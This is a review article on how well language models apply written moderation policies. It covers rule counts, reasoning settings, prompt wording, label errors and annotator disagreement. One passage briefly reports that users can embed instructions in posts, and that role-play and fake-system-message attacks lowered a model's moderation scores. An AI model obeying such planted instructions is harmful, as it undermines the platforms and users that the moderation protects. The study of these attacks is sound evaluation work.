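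The material also differs from ordinary moderation because the rules govern a chatbot's replies, not users' posts. But the steps are the same, and platforms' own rules contain similar structures. *Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reproduces illustrative advertising rules written by people. One bans images of people with a visible disease or deformity but permits images of medical procedures. Another bans images of a needle in someone's skin, with no exception. An advertisement showing a vaccination meets the exception to the disease rule but still breaks the needle rule, and a model that applied the exception too widely would allow it.

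### Exact match and the number of rules

Zhang, He and colleagues tested ten general-purpose models, each at its highest reasoning setting, along with five models that accept a written policy. GPT-5.5, which they rank first overall, identified all the violated rules and no others in 54.0% of cases with independent rules, 35.3% with linked rules and 12.9% with invented terms.

These percentages look like a steep decline in skill, but a longer list gives a model more chances to slip. Suppose a model judges each rule correctly with probability p and its errors are independent. It then gets all n rules right with probability pⁿ, so a score S implies p = S^(1/n). For GPT-5.5:

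- independent rules: 0.540^(1/16.1) ≈ 0.962
- linked rules: 0.353^(1/28.7) ≈ 0.964
- invented terms: 0.129^(1/33.0) ≈ 0.940

Accuracy per rule is about 96% at both of the first two levels. The added rules alone would have lowered the exact-match score from 54% to about 33%, slightly below GPT-5.5's actual 35.3%. The number of rules explains much less of the drop for invented terms. Going from 28.7 rules to 33 would have lowered the score only to about 30%, but it fell to 12.9%.

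The same calculation gives different results for other models. The third column below shows the score each model would have had on linked rules if its accuracy per rule were the same as on independent rules.

| Model | Independent rules | Linked rules, expected from their number alone | Linked rules, actual | Invented terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 54.0% | 33% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.1% | 38% | 30.4% | 13.7% |
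| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 41.0% | 20% | 30.2% | 13.1% |
| Grok 4.3 | 52.7% | 32% | 19.3% | 3.5% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 38.6% | 18% | 2.0% | 0.2% |

Exceptions and conditions evidently caused trouble for Grok 4.3, and gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, a policy-reading model from OpenAI, failed on them almost completely. Claude Opus 4.7's performance dropped somewhat more than the length of the list explains. Gemini did better than expected, probably because many of the added rules are easy. In the smart-home policy, six of the thirteen added rules depend on something that never happens, such as the user quoting a formal legal memo.

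A single accuracy figure obscures the difference between those easy rules and the harder ones. Among the independent rules, distractors cause few errors, and for many models more than 90% of the mistakes are on the other half, about 7.7 rules per policy. If all of GPT-5.5's errors were on that half, its accuracy there would be about 92%. Similarly, a steady 96% on linked rules could combine near-perfect accuracy on exceptions that plainly don't apply with much lower accuracy on those that do.

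The assumption that errors are independent is also doubtful, because one misreading can cause several. A model that wrongly applies an exception may both excuse a violation of the original rule and report a violation of the exception. When errors cluster, the same number of errors leaves more cases with none, so the calculation overstates accuracy per rule.

The paper's rule disagreement rate provides a check on this simple calculation. It divides a model's errors by the number of rules that either the model or the reference labels as violated. GPT-5.5's rate is 10.3% on independent rules, 15.3% on linked rules and 30.8% on invented terms. Combined with the average number of violated rules, these rates imply accuracies of 96.1–96.5%, 96.0–96.6% and 90.8–93.7% respectively, depending on how the errors divide between false positives and false negatives. The simple calculation is therefore about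 right for the first two levels but slightly overestimates accuracy on the third, where misunderstanding one definition can lead to wrong verdicts on every rule that uses it.

The drop on invented terms may not come entirely from the unfamiliar definitions. Zhang, He and colleagues present these policies as the linked-rule policies rewritten in a new vocabulary, but the policies also have a different author and more conditional rules, ten on average instead of seven. The rules' logic may have changed too, because one quality check requires each rewritten rule to keep its exact logical meaning while another requires different triggers and different logic.

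Whatever their cause, these failures are poor evidence that a learned sense of harm overrides the written rule, because a model has no earlier meaning of "Contested Standing" to fall back on. They look more like trouble keeping track of a complicated text. The same was true of the verdicts that changed when Li and colleagues shuffled the rules.

### Judging one rule at a time

If keeping track is the problem, dividing the task should help. In a second version of the test, the researchers had the model judge one rule per request, supplied it with the relevant parts of the policy, and combined the answers. The table gives exact-match scores.

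| Model | Method | Independent rules | Linked rules | Invented terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Whole policy | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | One rule at a time | 47.8% | 51.5% | 12.1% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | Whole policy | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | One rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

The gains on linked rules are very large, especially for gpt-oss-safeguard-120b. That model can apply an exception reasonably well when somebody has placed it beside the rule it modifies, but can't find and combine the two in a long policy. The gains therefore come as much from gathering the linked rules as from using separate requests. A platform that wanted the same gains would have to gather the rules itself and make about 29 requests per conversation instead of one.

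When the rules were independent, GPT-5.5 did worse judging them one at a time than reading the whole policy. Perhaps seeing neighbouring rules together helps a model notice how they differ. Refusals, which the scores exclude, may also explain part of the change. GPT-5.5 refused 7.9% of cases when it read whole policies and 2.1% when it judged single rules, so the two rows don't cover quite the same conversations.

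A model can also organise the work itself. Zhang, He and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.7 on a sample of 900 cases inside Claude Code, a program that lets a model work through a task in many steps. Its exact-match score on linked rules rose from 33.3% to 41.1%, while its scores on independent rules and invented terms rose by no more than a point. Li and colleagues built similar steps into their policy-reading model, which first identifies the intent behind a message, then selects the rules that seem relevant and assesses only those.

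### Typical errors

Zhang, He and colleagues examined samples of GPT-5.5's mistakes and named the most common cause for each kind of rule.

With ordinary rules, keyword matching accounted for 54% of the sampled errors. For example, one policy forbade the chatbot to suggest that an AI system could qualify as a co-author because of how much text it had written. The chatbot had said that "some might argue it deserves credit", but that most academic guidelines rule this out. GPT-5.5 flagged the reply even though the chatbot was reporting a view and went on to reject it.

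When distractors were present, 58% of the sampled errors came from dropping a qualifier. For example, one rule banned giving exact deadlines for deleting biometric data. The chatbot had suggested deleting the data "after the event, perhaps", and GPT-5.5 counted this as an exact deadline.

The main error with exceptions, found in 43% of the sample, was applying one whose conditions had not been met. In the paper's example, which concerns moderating videos of exorcisms, an exception applied if "the user's inquiry" was exclusively about balancing religious freedom against child welfare. One of the user's questions was about that balance, but others requested detailed criteria for removal, so according to the reference label the exception did not apply. GPT-5.5 took "inquiry" to mean only the question about balance, and so applied the exception. This is arguably a fair reading, and the policy's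 author could have prevented it by writing "every question the user asks".

Conditional rules produced a different kind of mistake. When a condition makes Rule 16 stricter and the chatbot fails to meet the stricter requirement, the correct answer lists Rule 16 but not the conditional rule. GPT-5.5 wrongly listed a conditional rule in 2% of linked-rule cases and 26% of invented-term cases. In the published example, it correctly reported Rule 16 but also listed two of the conditions attached to it. Exact match counts that answer as a failure, though a platform would have made the same decision about whether to block the reply. Some of the fall to 12.9% therefore comes from listing errors that wouldn't change that decision.

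### Whether longer reasoning helps

Many current models can write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, which costs time and money. Zhang, He and colleagues compared GPT-5.5 at its low and highest reasoning settings, using a more forgiving score called the rule matching rate, which averages four levels of tolerance. In a case with six violated rules, it gives full credit for a perfect list and half credit for a list with at most one false positive and one false negative. The highest setting scored 14.5 points higher on invented terms and 5.5 points higher on linked rules, but about the same on independent rules.

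Dong and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *GMP*, where they call explicit reasoning potentially counter-productive for following rules strictly. They tested two models on two tasks, with reasoning mode on and off. In the first task, the model had to name every category of harm in a text from a fixed set. The score was macro F1, which averages the F1 of all categories so that rare harms count as much as common ones. The second task used the four changing rule sets described earlier.

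| Model | Naming all harms, without → with reasoning | Changing rules, without → with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3.1 | 0.57 → 0.47 | 0.60 → 0.65 |
| GLM-4.5 | 0.58 → 0.52 | 0.57 → 0.55 |

Reasoning clearly hurt performance in the first task, but that task involves no unfamiliar policy. In the task that does involve one, DeepSeek improved with reasoning and GLM did slightly worse. The results don't support a general warning against reasoning about rules, though reasoning did raise DeepSeek's average response time from about 10 seconds to 70.

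Studies of guard models, which screen messages to and from an AI system, have also found little benefit from written reasoning. In *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, Na (2026) trained models with and without it on the same data and found that it did not improve accuracy, though Na adds that existing tests may be too easy to show a benefit. The version without reasoning reads at most 512 tokens (word fragments), while an average SafePyramid case with invented terms has about 4,300, so it could not have read the full policy.

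*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports that when a guard model reasoned again from scratch about the same text, its verdict changed only 2.5% of the time, and that the length of its reasoning barely correlated with correctness (−0.03). The paper infers that the reasoning may largely justify a verdict already reached. That is possible, but stable verdicts are weak evidence for it, because two sound chains of reasoning should also reach the same answer. The weak correlation with length is also hard to interpret, because models tend to write more about difficult cases, which could hide a real benefit from longer reasoning.

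Case difficulty seems to explain much of the disagreement. In *AdaGuard*, Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues (2026) had three models judge messages paired with rules, and estimated how hard each pair was from how much the models disagreed. Reasoning raised the F1 of a small Gemma model by 7 to 9 points on hard pairs but made little difference on easy ones.

Even on the pairs that the trained model chose to reason about, reasoning brought only a modest net benefit. By the end of training, it corrected a wrong verdict in about 23% of these pairs and made a correct one wrong in about 17%. A platform that looked only at the net gain of six points would miss that reasoning had changed the outcome for about 40% of the pairs.

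More reasoning doesn't always improve results, either. On a test of unfamiliar policies by Kazemi Rad and colleagues, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b had an F1 of 86.7% at its low reasoning setting, 86.6% at medium and 77.7% at high, where it took 63 seconds per item instead of 8. The paper doesn't explain the drop, which also appears on five tests of ordinary harmful content, including one where the low setting scored 100%. The cause may therefore be technical, such as answers that ran past a length limit.

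These results suggest that longer reasoning works better when a verdict depends on several linked rules or on new definitions, and that short answers work better when the rule is easy to apply. The evidence for longer reasoning is still thin. It comes mainly from one large model compared at two settings, and from small models tested with synthetic policies.

### Small changes in wording

A platform can also try to reduce errors by changing the policy's text. Palla and colleagues at Spotify tested how much wording matters, using 2,115 playlist requests that users had typed into a music service. Moderators had labelled the requests, and GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, sorted them into categories such as hate, self-harm and no violation.

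The researchers rewrote the policy in several styles while trying to keep its meaning the same. A version with bullet points and sections gave the highest accuracy, and a wordy version the lowest. Results also depended on whether they supplied the policy as plain text or in one of three data formats used by programmers. Adding facts and examples to the policy improved average accuracy, though unevenly across categories. The wordy version therefore did worst because its extra words carried no information, not because it was longer.

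Two of the versions, one with altered punctuation and the other with more concise phrasing, had almost identical accuracy (78.90% and 78.97%) but gave different verdicts on some requests. Two prompts that are each right about 79 requests in 100 could disagree on as many as 42, if they never made the same mistake. Editing the punctuation could therefore change what happens to particular users without changing the rule or the overall accuracy. Palla and colleagues recommend testing several phrasings before choosing one, and recording every change to the prompt and the reason for it.

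Stronger models may be less sensitive to such details. The experiment was small and used an old model, so its figures are weak evidence about current systems. Comparing verdicts item by item is still useful for any model, because an accuracy score does not show this kind of instability.

### Why a prompt alone may not govern a model

Neumann, Turk and colleagues argue in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (July 2026) that better wording cannot solve the underlying problem, because a platform's policy is only one of several layers of instructions. The instructions of the company that built the model take priority, so what a platform believes are hard rules are requests that the model may not fully obey. Users can also interfere by writing posts that contain instructions to the model.

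*GMP* offers a little evidence on that last danger. When Dong and colleagues added a role-playing attack to the text, DeepSeek-v3.1's macro F1 for naming harms fell from 0.57 to 0.42. A fake system message aimed at the changing-rules task lowered the model's score only from 0.60 to 0.58. Attacks can work, but they don't explain the ordinary errors that models make under changing rules.

Neumann and colleagues present no experiment, and their point that a prompt offers no guarantee would not by itself favour human reviewers, who offer none either. Their more distinctive argument is about communities that moderate themselves. By discussing hard cases, volunteer moderators learn what the community thinks and revise its rules. They lose that practice if a model decides the cases. They may also keep the prompt secret to make evasion harder, so members cannot see the rules that actually apply to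 them. Since a model also cannot be held accountable for its decisions, Neumann and colleagues conclude that it should only assist human moderators, and that members should be able to contest the outcome.

The importance of this concern depends on the platform. A large company that already forbids its reviewers to use discretion has little deliberation to lose, but a forum whose members write and enforce their own rules could lose a great deal, even if the model made fewer mistakes than they do.

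### Letting a model draft the policy

Wu and colleagues tried to automate the writing too. Their system, Deep Policy Research, starts from a one-sentence definition such as "content that promotes or glorifies violence". A language model proposes web searches, extracts possible rules from the results, removes or merges the weak and repetitive ones, and sorts the rest into sections. It then looks for gaps and searches again, for three rounds in total.

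On five categories from a public OpenAI test set, replacing the one-sentence definition with the drafted policies raised average F1 from 0.752 to 0.792 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.810 to 0.831 for Qwen2.5 7B. The researchers also tested the system on advertisements, where they could compare it with a policy written by experts. GPT-4o judged each advertisement, and the researchers changed only the policy section on the category being tested.

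| Category | No section | One sentence | Drafted by the system | Written by experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation | 0.714 | 0.701 | 0.727 | 0.740 |
| Exploitative images | 0.793 | 0.839 | 0.908 | 0.920 |
| Offensive content | 0.714 | 0.679 | 0.786 | 0.893 |
| Financial claims | 0.500 | 0.553 | 0.597 | 0.833 |

The drafts nearly matched the experts on misrepresentation and exploitative images but fell far short on financial claims. Wu and colleagues explain that this category depends on the company's own compliance language and disclaimers, which the system cannot find on the web. This fits the earlier conjecture that models lack platforms' unpublished rules, and shows how much having those rules can help a model.

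Three experienced reviewers rated the drafted rules, but their ratings were a poor guide to performance. They scored the financial rules highly, at 1.59 out of 2 for clarity and 1.69 for usefulness within the company, yet this was the category where the draft did worst compared with the expert policy. The reviewers also agreed with each other on these rules only about as much as they would by chance.

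For example, one drafted rule states that exploitative advertisements may involve using a dead celebrity's image for financial gain, which describes a practice without specifying what is banned. The experts' rule on the same subject bans images of well-known people who died in the last six months. A model can apply this rule to any photograph if it knows who is pictured and when they died.

Wu and colleagues also shortened the drafts, and they suggest that the summaries lost rare qualifiers that borderline verdicts depend on. Their results support this only weakly. Shortening lowered the misrepresentation score from 0.727 to 0.701 with one answer per advertisement, but raised it from 0.740 to 0.779 with a majority vote over ten answers.

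### Turning a vague rule into testable conditions

Writing a policy for a model tends to move decisions from the reviewer to the policy's author. Vys' *[What It Takes] To Write LLM-Friendly Content Moderation Policy* describes this for a policy on self-harm among teenagers, which Vys, a child-safety organisation, developed with Zentropi. Writing it meant assigning each kind of content, separately for two age bands, to one of four outcomes: remove the post, hide it from recommendations and add a warning, hide it from recommendations only, or leave it alone. A post expressing active suicidal thoughts is removed under the policy for ages 13 to 15, but under the one for ages 13 to 17 it stays up with a warning and is hidden from recommendations. Vys acknowledges that the evidence was incomplete and that it accepted more wrongful removals to protect the younger group.

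The same method can be applied to a rule for an online game that reads simply: "Do not harass other players." A testable version might be:

- **Target:** The message addresses or names another player in the same match.
- **Conduct:** The message (a) threatens that player, (b) insults the player over anything except how they play, or (c) comes after the player has asked the sender to stop.
- **Definition:** An insult that includes a word for an age group counts as an insult over age.
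- **Exception:** Part (b) does not apply if the player used the same word against the sender earlier in the match.
- **Default:** If the chat log does not show an earlier insult or a request to stop, assume there was none.

Remove the message if it meets the target condition and any part of the conduct condition, unless the exception applies.

This version allows "You play like trash" unless the opponent has asked the sender to stop. It requires removing "You play like trash, grandpa" because the definition counts "grandpa" as a reference to age. The exception would allow the message if the opponent had called the sender "grandpa" first. The sender can see which condition led to the removal and dispute it.

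Adding conditions to a rule makes it more precise but can make the model less accurate, because the model then has several judgements to make instead of one. If it got each of five judgements right 96% of the time, independently, it would get all five right in only about 82% of cases. Not every error would change the verdict, but a rule with twenty careful conditions could easily produce more mistakes than one with five.

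The other drawback is that reviewers lose discretion. A player who types "nice shot" after each of an opponent's forty misses has not explicitly threatened or insulted anyone, so the rule allows it until the opponent objects. A human reviewer working from the vague rule would probably call it harassment. The new rule also removes a message in which one brother calls another "grandpa", even if they call each other that over voice chat, because the chat log contains no earlier use of the word. A reviewer who knew them could have allowed it.

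The author could add conditions for sarcasm and for friends, and more as new cases appeared. Palla and colleagues worry that platforms will instead choose rules that a model can process easily over rules that suit their users. They compare this to the American Television Code of the 1950s and 1960s, whose standard guidelines made local stations' programmes more alike. In the game, such a rule would ban every word for an age group. The model would have no exception to apply, but the rule would remove the brothers' joke even when both of them had typed it.

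## What counts as the right answer on a borderline item

A model's error rate is the share of its verdicts that differ from the reference labels, so it is only as trustworthy as those labels. Almost any reviewer would label a blatant violation the same way, but reviewers often disagree on borderline items, and the tester has to decide whose verdict counts as correct.

### Why reviewers disagree

Suppose two reviewers apply Policy B to "you play like trash, grandpa". One removes the message and the other passes it. The second reviewer may have skimmed it and missed the last word. If both read it carefully, they may disagree because Policy B doesn't specify whether a stock taunt counts as an insult based on age.

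Clearer wording would not end every dispute. If the policy banned only insults that a reasonable player would find humiliating, two careful reviewers could agree on what the rule means and still disagree about "grandpa", because one finds it affectionate and the other cruel. The platform can settle the question with a stricter rule, but it would be choosing between two defensible judgements rather than correcting a mistake.

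*Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) draws on a review of 132 publications and interviews with ten researchers to examine how labelling goes wrong. It distinguishes careless errors, ambiguous instructions, subjective judgements and items that lack the deciding fact, such as whether the two players are friends. Confusing these causes can lead to the wrong remedy. The paper cites annotation managers who treated widespread disagreement as carelessness and refused to pay large numbers of annotators, which would not fix an ambiguous instruction.

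Asking the same person again later helps to tell the causes apart, because someone who slipped will probably answer differently, while someone with a settled view will repeat it. Researchers rarely do this. Harvey and colleagues cite a count of 56 papers reporting such a check, out of more than 80,000 in a large archive of language-processing research.

For offensive language, carelessness seems to be a minor cause of disagreement between labellers, at least after basic quality control. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on disagreement, cites a study that found subjectivity was the main source. *Is LLM an Overconfident Judge?* (Lu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers re-examined 2,570 disputed tweets from one collection and found labelling errors in only 12.

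### Agreement beyond chance

Two reviewers who pass nearly everything will agree most of the time even if they never flag the same post. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of posts on which the reviewers agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each reviewer flags posts. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0.

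Suppose two reviewers agree on 90 of 100 posts and each flags 20. By chance, both would flag 4% of posts (0.2 × 0.2) and both would pass 64% (0.8 × 0.8), so chance agreement (pₑ) is 0.68. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.69. Both reviewers flagged 15 of the same posts, and each flagged five that the other passed. Although they agreed on 90% of all posts, they disagreed on ten of the 25 that at least one of them flagged.

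Correcting for chance agreement matters most when violations are rare. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), annotators agreed on whether a post was a scam for more than 97% of posts, but a version of kappa for more than two annotators averaged only 0.25. For adult content, with similar raw agreement, it averaged 0.71. If two reviewers each flag 20 of 1,000 posts but only five of the same ones, they agree on 970 posts, yet kappa is about 0.23.

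When annotators in the same study sorted posts into hateful, offensive and neutral, kappa was 0.50. Agreement can be much lower on hard cases. Majumdar and colleagues asked annotators to choose the better verdict on Bluesky posts where two models disagreed, and kappa was only 0.27.

A high kappa doesn't show that the labels are right. If two reviewers both assume that "age" in Policy B means old age, they will both pass an insult to children, and both will be wrong. Even the label "borderline" is open to dispute. *AMEL* (2026) studied how earlier messages affect models' judgements. Its author sorted 63 test items into clear and ambiguous ones, then sorted them again a week later without seeing the first labels, and gave 60 the same label. But when other people rated the items, the majority view moved ten of the 21 that the author had originally called ambiguous to "clear".

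### How wrong labels distort an error rate

Let r be the share of items on which a model is truly wrong, and e the share on which the reference label is wrong. With only two possible verdicts, the model and the label differ when exactly one of them is wrong. If their errors are independent, the observed error rate is:

r(1 − e) + e(1 − r)

With a true error rate of 5% and label errors of 10%, the observed error rate is 0.045 + 0.095, or 14%. The model appears to be wrong almost three times as often as it is, and about two thirds of its apparent errors are label errors. Label errors also make improvements harder to see. If a new version cut the true error rate from 5% to 2%, the observed rate would fall only from 14% to 11.6%.

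It is doubtful that model errors and label errors are independent on borderline items, because a post that confuses the labellers may well confuse the model too. If the model is wrong on 5% of items and the labels are wrong on 10%, the observed error rate depends on how many of those errors coincide. If all the model's errors fell on wrongly labelled items, the model and the labels would agree on those items and the observed rate would be 5%. If the errors never coincided, it would be 15%. A tester therefore needs to know how much the errors overlap, even when both error rates are known exactly.

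Label errors can also lean in one direction. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) used a language model to relabel 7,838 texts that people had already labelled for hate. The model disagreed with the human labels on 13.6% of the texts, marking 748 as hateful that people had not, but only 270 as not hateful that people had marked hateful. If the human labels are right, a test that relied on this model's labels would overrate any model that flags too much and make a more accurate one seem to miss violations.

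### Who makes the labels

Labels often come from members of the public because they can label large collections cheaply. The tweets that Lu and colleagues used come from *Agreeing to Disagree* (2021), which recruited annotators through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Three linguists first labelled a sample of the tweets. The researchers then checked the annotators against the tweets on which all three linguists agreed, and discarded the work of anyone who got fewer than 70% right. This screens out careless annotators, but the labels still record what the remaining ones find offensive rather than what a platform forbids.

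Researchers can instead tell annotators to apply set criteria regardless of their own views, which is closer to moderation. *Mitigating Biases to Embrace Diversity* (2024) calls this prescriptive annotation, but warns that people outside a community may still misread its language and that better task design cannot easily fix this.

Trained reviewers know how a platform has decided similar cases. *Case as Judge* (2026) describes a system that judges posts by comparing them with past decisions. Twenty senior moderators labeled its first cases over five rounds, and when the policy changes, moderators find the affected cases and revise their labels. But if experienced reviewers set the answers for a test, they may rely on internal guidance that the model never receives, so the model could lose marks for following the published policy exactly.

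The people who write a policy are the best judges of an ambiguous rule because they can say what they meant by it. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) uses labels from policy specialists to evaluate both language models and ordinary reviewers. The model-based labeller's F1 came within about 0.5% of the reviewers'. This design is unusually fair because it also measures the reviewers' error rate. But policy writers, too, may know things that the text omits. If the writer of Policy B always intended to allow "grandpa" but never wrote that down, a model that removes the message has reasonably interpreted an incomplete rule.

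Committees of language models are the cheapest source of reference answers for long policies. If three models each err on 10% of items, their majority vote is wrong on 2.8% when their errors are independent, but on 10%, the same as a single model, when they all err on the same items. Models trained on similar text with similar safety tuning probably share many errors, especially where a common notion of harm conflicts with the policy's rule.

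Suppose all three committee members wrongly remove "you play like trash" under Policy B. The reference label becomes "violating", and the answer of a model that reads the policy correctly is scored as a false negative. The test then rewards agreement with the committee even when the committee is wrong, so it can't show that a model is better than the committee. Model committees produced most of the labels for *GMP* and *SafePyramid*, and a single model's scores determined those for *DECO*. *GMP* also classed an item as "simple" when all three members agreed, so an item they all got wrong would be classed as simple and have the wrong reference label.

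*RuleSafe-VL* (2026), a test with images and text, reduces this circularity. GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.6 each judge every case twice, and human experts decide any case where the four judgements differ. The experts also check 300 of the unanimous cases for errors the models share. The researchers then remove the cases the experts still find ambiguous, which creates a different problem.

### What happens when testers drop disputed items

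The tweets in Lu and colleagues' study show how much removing borderline items can change a score. Five annotators labelled each of the 10,753 tweets, which are about the pandemic, the 2020 American election and Black Lives Matter. The researchers asked twelve models from 2024 or earlier whether each tweet was offensive, and counted the annotators' majority view as correct. GPT-4o had the highest overall accuracy. The last column of the table follows from the vote, because three of the five annotators are in the majority when they split 3–2.

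| Annotators' vote | Tweets | GPT-4o's accuracy | Annotators in the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 4,535 | 94.0% | 100% |
| 4–1 | 3,156 | 80.7% | 80% |
| 3–2 | 3,062 | 59.9% | 60% |

GPT-4o's accuracy was 80.4% on the whole collection, 88.5% without the 3–2 splits, and 94.0% on the unanimous tweets alone. The 3–2 splits make up 28% of the tweets but 58% of the model's apparent errors. A platform can't remove such posts from its queue, so a test that leaves them out will overstate how well a model would do on the queue.

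Keeping borderline items isn't a complete solution, because a 3–2 label could easily have gone the other way with five different people. GPT-4o matched the majority on 59.9% of these tweets, about the same as an annotator picked at random, who matches it on 60%. Even that 60% overstates the annotator's agreement with the others, because the annotator's own vote counts toward the majority. Without that vote, the other four are either tied or mostly opposed to the annotator. The unanimous tweets are better evidence of a weakness, because GPT-4o disagreed with all five people on 6% of them.

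The models also tended to flag tweets that a narrow majority of annotators would have allowed. On tweets that annotators judged inoffensive by 3–2, the models' accuracy was only 45.8%. Having several such models vote would probably not correct this, even though Lu and colleagues found that the models often disagreed with one another on disputed tweets.

### Confidence where people are divided

Lu and colleagues also examined whether models become less certain when people disagree. They ran each model five times per tweet, with more randomness each time, and treated the share of "offensive" answers as the model's confidence. They then took the squared difference between that share and the share of annotators who had called the tweet offensive, and averaged it over all tweets.

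For GPT-4o, the average was 0.05 on unanimous tweets and 0.19 on 3–2 splits. A model that never changed its answer, and agreed with the majority on 60% of the 3–2 splits, would score 0.24 on them (0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6²). A model whose answers split exactly as the annotators' did would score zero. GPT-4o's answers therefore varied a little, but it was much closer to the model that never changes its answer. The kappa between a model's repeated answers stayed above 0.75 on these tweets.

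Lu and colleagues call this overconfidence. It is a problem for any platform that hopes to find difficult posts by asking a model the same question several times, because the model will often repeat one answer to a question that divides people. But each annotator judged a tweet only once, and people asked five times might be just as consistent as the models. Platforms also want consistent verdicts, provided the verdicts follow their policy, but this experiment tested judgements of offensiveness, not the application of a policy.

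Training only on disputed tweets changed confidence more than accuracy. When the researchers trained Llama 3 8B on 3–2 splits alone, its squared difference on new splits fell from 0.23 to 0.17, while its accuracy rose only from 54% to 56%. Training on tweets from all three levels of agreement raised accuracy on the splits to 64% but lowered the squared difference only to 0.22.

### Moderators who overrule one another

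*The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) uses 4.3 million real moderation decisions (approvals and removals) from 24 Reddit communities that publish their moderation logs. Cases in which at least two moderators took opposite actions made up 13.5% of the total.

Many of these disputes did not involve borderline content. In 87% of them, a bot acted first and a person last, usually to restore something the bot had removed. One filter mistakenly removed a comment containing "entrenched" because the letters "tren" matched a ban on transgender topics.

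The researchers gave six models a community's description, its rules and a comment, and treated the moderators' last action as the correct answer. The score is macro F1 over removals and approvals. The table shows four of the six models.

| Model | People only, no dispute | People only, disputed | Bot involved, disputed | Bot involved, no dispute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.59 | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.39 |
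| Gemini Flash | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.51 |

All four models did worse when human moderators had disagreed. Alipour and colleagues conclude that such cases are inherently hard and that more capable models may not be enough. The last column makes this explanation less convincing, since the models did equally badly on undisputed decisions by bots.

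Something besides disagreement must therefore also lower the scores, most likely missing information. Almost 40% of the comments entered the logs because moderators were reviewing a whole thread, and some removals depend on the age of the user's account. In one disputed case, moderators removed a cheerful remark about buying during quiet moments at work, for no reason evident in its wording.

The last action is also a weak standard of correctness. When one human moderator reversed another, the second had on average only 51 more days of moderating experience. Even on undisputed human decisions, the models scored about 0.6, while random guessing would score about 0.5 if approvals and removals were equally common. Such low scores on the easiest cases suggest that the logs are a poor test of whether a model can read a policy.

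Asking people to compare two posts instead of judging one avoids part of the difficulty, because they can often rank the posts without being sure that either breaks the rule. In *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025), 1,854 American adults and several reasoning models saw pairs of posts and chose the one more likely to violate a policy resembling X's. But the human participants were members of the public, not experts, and a platform eventually has to decide about a single post.

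### Equally accurate models with different verdicts

Even with perfect labels, an error rate does not show which posts a model gets wrong. In *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024) trained the same small toxicity classifier 40 times on the same data, changing only the random seed, which sets some of the starting values and the order of the training examples. They discarded five versions that performed worse than a published reference model and compared the other 35 on four public test sets.

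At least two of the 35 versions disagreed on 34.2% of the texts, while any two versions disagreed on 8.3% on average. Training more versions can raise the first figure but not lower it, so the second is a better guide to what would happen if a platform replaced one version with another. In a second experiment, with 16 versions of a different classifier, the corresponding figures were 23.9% and 6.9%.

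Gomez and colleagues overstate their result when they compare the classifiers to judges who flip coins in 34% of cases. If every contested verdict were a coin flip, any two versions would disagree on about 17% of all texts, twice the actual figure. By the paper's calculation, the versions split 86% to 14% on a typical contested text. The test sets were also very hard for these classifiers. The reference model's accuracy was 83% on the set that matched its training data, but 58 to 68% on the other three.

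The versions conflicted more often on texts that had divided human annotators, but they also conflicted on texts about which the annotators were unanimous. Some of the inconsistency therefore comes from the training process rather than the content. These were fixed-category classifiers, so the percentages do not carry over to general-purpose models, but Palla and colleagues saw a similar effect when small edits to a prompt changed individual verdicts and left accuracy almost the same.

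### What the older tests measured

Many published scores still come from test sets that predate most work on written policies, including OpenAI's from 2022 and ToxicChat from 2023. OpenAI's set covers broad categories such as hate, violence and sexual content. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, the paper it accompanied, acknowledges that much of the data comes from an American context and that majority votes can override minority opinions.

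Both sets can show whether a model recognises common kinds of harm, but they are weak evidence of whether it follows a particular policy. Zhang and colleagues reduced OpenAI's labels to a single harmful-or-not verdict and compared it with their DECO labels. The two matched on 86% of texts for the appearance criterion, 75% for intent and 70% for instruction. A model could therefore reproduce OpenAI's labels perfectly and still differ from the DECO instruction label on 30% of texts.

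HateModerate, also from 2023, came closer to the task by matching examples to the individual rules of Facebook's hate speech policy. It can show which rules a detector tends to miss. But it uses only one policy, so the correct verdict on each example never changes, and a detector that had learned Facebook's rules in training could score well without reading any policy.

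## Error rates on posts from real platforms

Research datasets usually contain a far higher proportion of violations than a platform's ordinary traffic, and few record what the platform decided. ModerationBench, which Majumdar and colleagues published in September 2026, includes a sample of ordinary traffic from Bluesky, a social network that makes its moderation labels public. The researchers could therefore compare language models with the moderation system Bluesky uses.

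### Four groups of Bluesky posts

The test contains 4,000 posts in four groups of 1,000:

- **Random posts** come from everything that users posted between March and December 2025.
- **Moderated posts** had received one of nine Bluesky labels, such as "porn", "self-harm", "rude" or "threat".
- **Near-moderated posts** had no label but closely resembled the moderated ones.
- **Safe posts** come from verified accounts of news organisations, universities, governments and similar bodies.

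Two of the paper's authors judged every post against Bluesky's label definitions, with a kappa of 0.813, and a third settled most of their disagreements. They found violations in 2.7% of the random posts, 83.7% of the moderated posts, 34.6% of the near-moderated posts and none of the safe posts.

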